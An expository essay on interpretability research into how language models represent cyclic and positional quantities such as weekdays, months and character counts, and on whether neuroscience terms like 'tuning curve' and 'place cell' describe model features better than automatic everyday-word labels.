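A network that can multiply waves in x by waves in y can therefore build a wave in x + y. For each period, the outputs of several neurons add up to an arrow that points at the answer, as in the cricket example.

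The neurons' tuning curves show a code comparable to that of grid cell modules. The comparison doesn't extend to the mechanism, because nothing in layer 18 maintains the sum or updates it over time. The network receives two numbers, adds them once and passes on the result.

Feucht and colleagues also tried to set the sum directly. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and turning the circles to the angles for 6 should change the answer from July to June. For a target sum n′, they set the two coordinates of each circle to

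α r sin(2πn′/T) and α r cos(2πn′/T),

where r is the circle's natural radius on that prompt and α controls the strength. The answers shifted to the target in all the tasks, even though the probes had been trained only on ordinary sums. But the researchers used α = 10, which makes each circle ten times its natural size. They take this to mean that the circles alone may not fully override later computation. In a footnote to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, they call their story "compelling, but incomplete".

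The transplants between sums and calendar questions used activations the model had produced itself, so the enlarged circles do not weaken the conclusion that Llama computes 14 before answering February. It is still uncertain whether the six circles contain everything later layers use to read the sum. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, and they studied only this model and only questions that count forwards.

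### Why steering along the circle still works

Researchers can change Llama's answers by moving its activations around the month circle, which may seem odd if Llama doesn't use that circle to add. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this with the same model in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They grouped the activations at layer 28 by correct answer, averaged each group and drew a smooth closed curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation along the curve in 50 steps. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the model's top answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday.

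Moving in a straight line worked less well. If the seven days are evenly spaced on the circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the centre. Along such lines, the model's most likely day jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes words other than days became more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the answers strayed from the model's natural ones over the whole path. The total for weekdays was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09.

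The two findings are compatible because the experiments intervened at different points in the model. By layer 28, the model has finished the addition in layer 18, and a circle of answers has formed at the final token. Steering there changes the result after the model has calculated it. Engels and colleagues intervened in early layers, on the token for the starting day, so they changed one of the numbers being added. They used other models, so this explanation assumes that those models calculate in a similar way. The circle appears both before and after the calculation, and intervening at either point can change the answer without showing how the model does the addition.

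A thermostat with a round dial is a rough analogy. Turning the dial changes the room's temperature, and the dial shows the setting accurately, but the boiler doesn't heat water by rotating anything.

### Seven places or a continuous ring

A ring attractor should also be able to stay stable at any point on its ring. The smooth steering at layer 28 might suggest that the weekday circle has meaningful positions between the days. Engels and colleagues found some direct evidence of them. In Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

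Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for these intermediate positions and found little sign of them. They drew the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues but steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 2, on the day's token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". The effect on later layers came in steps, hardly changing while the activation was near a weekday and changing rapidly between two weekdays. Steering along the same curve at layer 28, where few layers remain to turn small differences into large ones, had a smoother effect. The steps also appeared on Wurgaft and colleagues' prompts.

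The researchers could reproduce the effect of early and late times, but it was small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's guess at a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction that separates late times from early ones changed it by one to two hours. Llama therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday circle.

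Uncertainty between two days doesn't fill the gaps either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre. When the two days were equally likely, the average radius was 21 to 27% smaller than when the day was certain. In ordinary web text, the context shifted the activations for all seven days together, and once the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

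Error correction is a simpler explanation for the seven preferred positions on the circle than a ring attractor. Khona and Fiete note that a few feedforward steps are enough to correct errors in a stored pattern, and a model that treats everything near Monday as Monday is doing something similar. The seven positions do resemble what remains of a ring attractor after its connections have been disturbed. The contrast between the days and the gaps also grew from layer to layer, as would happen if activations were flowing towards seven stable points. However, the insensitive regions extend inwards and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly small changes affect later layers, which does not show whether an activation pushed along a spoke would return to the circle.

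Gupta and colleagues caution that part of the pattern comes from the model's tendency to predict the names of weekdays, although a weaker version remained when they removed those names from the output. It is also unclear how reliably low sensitivity identifies the activations that a model normally produces. Weekdays may be a special case, because there are only seven of them and text rarely refers to anything in between. The researchers have not yet repeated the tests on a continuous quantity such as colour.

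## What ordinary-word labels leave out

Calling the weekday circle a ring attractor would claim more than researchers have shown, but labels in everyday words can leave out facts that researchers have already measured. These labels are common because a large dictionary contains too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe them.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes two widely used methods for labelling features. In one, the labelling model reads the five passages that activated a feature most strongly, with the strength of the response beside each token. It then completes the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". In the other, it reads 20 passages with markers around the active tokens.

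Both methods work well for a Golden Gate Bridge feature, because the bridge will appear in nearly every passage, but poorly for a character-count feature, whose strongest passages may share no word or topic. The numbers beside the tokens show how the response rises and falls, but the labelling model would have to count the characters since the last line break to interpret them.

### Labels that missed the variable

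Gurnee and colleagues had this trouble with dozens of features that seemed vaguely about newlines. That description was accurate, since the character count starts at a newline, but it applied equally well to features for the current count, the line width and the space remaining, which do different jobs in the model. The researchers suspect that better automatic labels, made partly by AI agents, would have helped. An agent could presumably run the kind of test on artificial text that finally distinguished the features.

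Sinii and Balagansky found that automatic labels often sounded plausible but missed the features' tuning to position. They ranked the features in a Llama-3.1-8B dictionary by how much their average activation varied with position in the line, because a search for features that rise or fall steadily could miss one that peaks in the middle. Feature 126269, which peaks near 62 characters, ranked fourth.

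The paper doesn't quote the label of feature 126269. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, labels another feature from the same dictionary, number 126689, as "programming-related terms and references to data manipulations or settings", which is typical of its labels. That feature may have nothing to do with position, but even an accurate label in this style would leave out the fact that a feature peaks at 62 characters.

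The third example, from Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, is a curve in a language model's activations that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". It runs from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". Goodfire's researchers list the automatic labels of 23 sparse autoencoder features that reconstruct the curve. One is "Words beginning with 'Hor'", and others name "Mor", "Dor" and "Port". Seventeen of the labels concern words or fragments containing the letters "or". The other six concern different subjects, including boundaries between XML tags and the sides of triangles. None of the 23 labels mentions rhyme or how words end.

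Someone reading the whole list might notice the "or" but would probably take it for a spelling pattern, and someone reading one label at a time would have no reason to connect the features. Bhalla and colleagues warn that inspecting features in isolation can lead researchers to "hallucinate" a meaning that isn't there. The individual labels could still be correct, since a feature could be most active on words beginning with "Hor" in ordinary text and also help to reconstruct the rhyme curve. Goodfire gives no tuning curves for these features, so the list doesn't show whether they do both.

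"How well a word rhymes with 'door'" is also an everyday description, and it fits the curve well. So the problem here comes from labelling features one at a time rather than from using everyday words. Neuroscience terms would not have solved it either, because a researcher has to choose a variable to plot a tuning curve, and nobody had reason to choose rhyme before seeing the curve.

### One feature described both ways

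Take the Haiku feature that is active from about 45 to 65 characters. A label based on the researchers' first impression would be "newlines and line-broken text". In the borrowed terms, the feature has a bump-shaped tuning curve over the number of characters since the last line break, with a peak near 55 and a receptive field about 20 characters wide, and it belongs to a population code of ten features. Only the second description includes:

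- the variable, which is characters since the last line break and not, for example, tokens or words
- the preferred value, about 55
- the width, about 20 characters
- the overlap with the feature for 35 to 55 characters, since both are active between 45 and 55
- the existence of neighbours, which cover the rest of the line
- the need to read the features together, because one feature's response can fit two different counts

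We can use these details to predict how the features respond. Suppose both features have the Gaussian tuning curve from the first section, with σ = 5 and peaks at 45 and 55. Each responds at 14% of its maximum at the edges of its range. The table gives the expected responses as fractions of the maximum. These values illustrate the description and are not measurements from Haiku.

| Characters since the line break | Feature for 35 to 55 | Feature for 45 to 65 |
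|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The feature for 45 to 65 characters should be inactive at 30, strongly active at 60 and inactive again at 90. A reader who had only the label "newlines and line-broken text" would not expect any difference, because all three positions are in line-broken text. The table also shows why the features have to be read together, since the second responds equally at 50 and 60 characters and only the first distinguishes the two.

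Other predictions concern changes to the text. If a researcher inserted a line break where the feature is most active, the feature should become inactive, then active again about 45 characters later. Swapping words for others of the same length should make little difference. If the feature also responded at 90 characters, the researcher would have to give up the single-bump description.

A careful sentence in everyday words can convey much of the same information. "Active about 45 to 65 characters into a line" gives the variable, the width and roughly the preferred value, and leaves out only the other features. It also tells the reader more than "place cell" without numbers. A term like "tuning curve" has the advantage of reminding the researcher which numbers to supply.

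Everyday labels work better for scales whose parts already have names in English than for position in a line of text, where English has no such names. Goodfire labels a feature at one end of the temperature curve "Cold weather and its effects", which conveys both the variable and a rough preferred value. Gurnee and colleagues describe features in Haiku's first layer as responding to short, medium and long words. These descriptions don't show that some tokens activate both the medium and the long feature, or that some common tokens activate none of them.

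### Structured labels and how researchers score them

Boggust and colleagues tried to make labels more exact with semantic regexes, which are short formulas built from three basic parts. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches all forms of a word, and a field matches a category such as colours. Other parts add a context or combine patterns. They surveyed thousands of features and extended the language until it could describe every feature they examined.

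The formula language has no dedicated part for a range of numbers. A researcher could write "45 to 65 characters into a line" as a context, but the formula doesn't require a peak or a width. The formulas were still about as accurate as free-text labels, and they were shorter, with a median length of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for the two free-text methods.

However, leaving a number out of the label may not lower those accuracy scores. In several of the tests, a model uses the label to tell passages that activate the feature from random ones. Fixed-width text is probably rare among random passages, so the label "line-broken text" could score well for a feature that responds to only part of each line. Boggust and colleagues note that slightly broad descriptions do well on these tests. A stricter test would compare positions 30, 60 and 90 on the same line.

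### Describing monkey neurons in words

Neuroscientists have also begun to borrow methods from neural network research. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used language models to describe neurons in the macaque visual cortex. They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, and 205 in V4, a later area.

For each neuron, the researchers had a "digital twin", a network trained to predict the neuron's responses. They ran 1.2 million photographs through it and picked the 15 that should excite the neuron most. Gemini 3.0 Pro described these photographs and summarised what they had in common. For neurons with enough background activity, the researchers did the same with the 15 photographs that should suppress the neuron most. An image generator drew new pictures from each summary, and the twin predicted the neuron's response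 to them. The table shows how often the predicted response to the best picture was within the strongest or weakest 5% of responses to the photographs.

| Area and target | Pictures from the description | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|
| V4, strongest 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V1, strongest 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V4, weakest 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, weakest 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions reliably captured what a neuron responds to, but often not where it should appear, how large it should be or at what angle. The researchers therefore rotated, resized and shifted each picture to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. They did the same with the random pictures, so the large gap shows that the descriptions are informative. But angle is central to the tuning of a V1 neuron, and the search could supply an angle that the description left out. For these neurons, the 96.1%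 measures the descriptions and the search together.

The test also concerns only the extremes of the response, so a description can pass without indicating how quickly the response falls as the picture changes. The width of a tuning curve measures this. Lad and colleagues did check whether neurons with similar descriptions had similar activity. The correlation was 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1.

They offer several possible explanations for the poor result on suppression in V1. The pictures that suppress a neuron may be too varied for one description, or the image generator may draw fine stripes and precise angles badly. Their experiment can't separate these explanations from a limit of language itself. They never showed the new pictures to a monkey, and they included only neurons the twins predicted well (84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4).

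Neuroscientists can describe a V1 neuron better with a formula than with words. A Gabor function, which is a wave under a bell-shaped curve, gives the angle and spacing of the stripes the neuron responds to most strongly. No equally general formula exists for V4 neurons, which may respond to something like a glossy, eye-like shape, so a verbal description adds more there. A character-count feature is more like a V1 neuron, because its important property is a number.

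### Geometric terms

A geometric description may be enough to give the numbers without mentioning the brain. The Haiku feature is a bump along a curve. The position on the curve is the variable, the bump has a peak and a width, and neighbouring bumps overlap. Between two peaks, the relative strength of the two responses gives the position. This description covers every item in the list above.

Gurnee and colleagues treat the set of active features and the position on the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but they use the geometric one, which is often shorter, for much of their explanation. Describing a boundary head through features requires listing how each count feature interacts with each width feature, which would be 100 pairs if there were ten of each. In geometric terms, the head rotates one curve until it lines up with the other. The researchers call the added complexity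 of the longer description a "complexity tax".

The geometry also predicts ringing, unlike the comparison with place cells. A feature's threshold may hide this effect by setting weak responses to zero. The researchers also treat the length of the vector within those six dimensions as the model's confidence in its count, which a tuning curve averaged over many lines would not show.

The drawback is that someone has to find the curve first. Gurnee and colleagues say this takes researchers a lot of time and is hard for concepts with no obvious scale. They used only features to explain how Haiku predicts the next word. "Manifold" can also imply more than researchers know, as Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge, so "curve" is often the safer word.

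### Newly coined words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, would prefer new words. They assume that machines divide up the world differently from people, so a familiar word will usually fit a machine's concept badly. Their example is a unit in an OpenAI network that researchers called the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that the unit's concept probably differs from the human one. The same reasoning counts against "place cell", because people may expect a unit with that name to be something they already know.

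Hewitt and colleagues largely accept that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. They still argue for new words, because nobody would want to describe a house every time they needed the word "house". They add that a useful word must be neither too narrow nor too broad. By that standard, a word for "about 55 characters into a line" would be too narrow to catch on. A word for the whole family of count features might work, with a number to identify each member.

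Their experiments add new words to a language model's vocabulary without changing the rest of the model. One word controls the length of the model's answers, and another stands for the model's concept of a good answer. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), models also explain in their own language what such words mean. These methods define a word through the text a model reads and writes, so they would not by themselves identify a feature in the residual stream.

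Researchers can still coin names, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "break predictor". Readers can roughly guess what that term means, but there is no established way to measure what a new term names.

### The case for the borrowed terms

The term "tuning curve" refers to a specific method, which is to measure how a unit's response changes as an input property varies. It also points researchers to a literature on known mistakes, such as inferring a microprocessor transistor's function from its apparent tuning, and on controls, such as comparison with an untrained network.

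In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, for example, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether "place-cell" tiling extends beyond character counts to the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, the rows of a table and the size of numbers. For each quantity, they plotted the tuning curves of the 20 features that varied most with it. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its mean. In Gemma-2-2B, at the layer with the most selective features, 15 of the 20 met this criterion for brackets, 7 for indentation, 8 for table rows and 12 for number size.

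Bassi and Tomar nevertheless conclude that number size is the clear failure, because its tuning curves are erratic and none of its features rises or falls steadily with the number. The second reason is weak evidence against tiling, since a feature for the middle of a range should rise and then fall. How hard the threshold is to pass also depends on how many values a quantity has. If the mean gives every value equal weight, a feature that responds equally to two of the six indentation levels has a peak exactly three times its mean and fails, while one that responds equally to two of the eleven bracket depths has a peak 5.5 times its mean and passes.

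Their geometric measure separates the cases better. One dimension accounts for more than 90% of the variance between the average activations for brackets, while four or five are required to account for that much for number size.

Even the result for brackets does not fully fit the term "place cell". Place cells have preferred locations spread throughout an environment, so a reader who knows the term would expect some tuning curves to peak at middle depths. Of the three curves that Bassi and Tomar present as typical, one shows a response only at depth 0, one rises steadily and one peaks at the greatest depth. The average activations for depths 2 to 10 are almost identical. Sinii and Balagansky's position features do have peaks in the middle of the range, and these are spread along almost the whole line.
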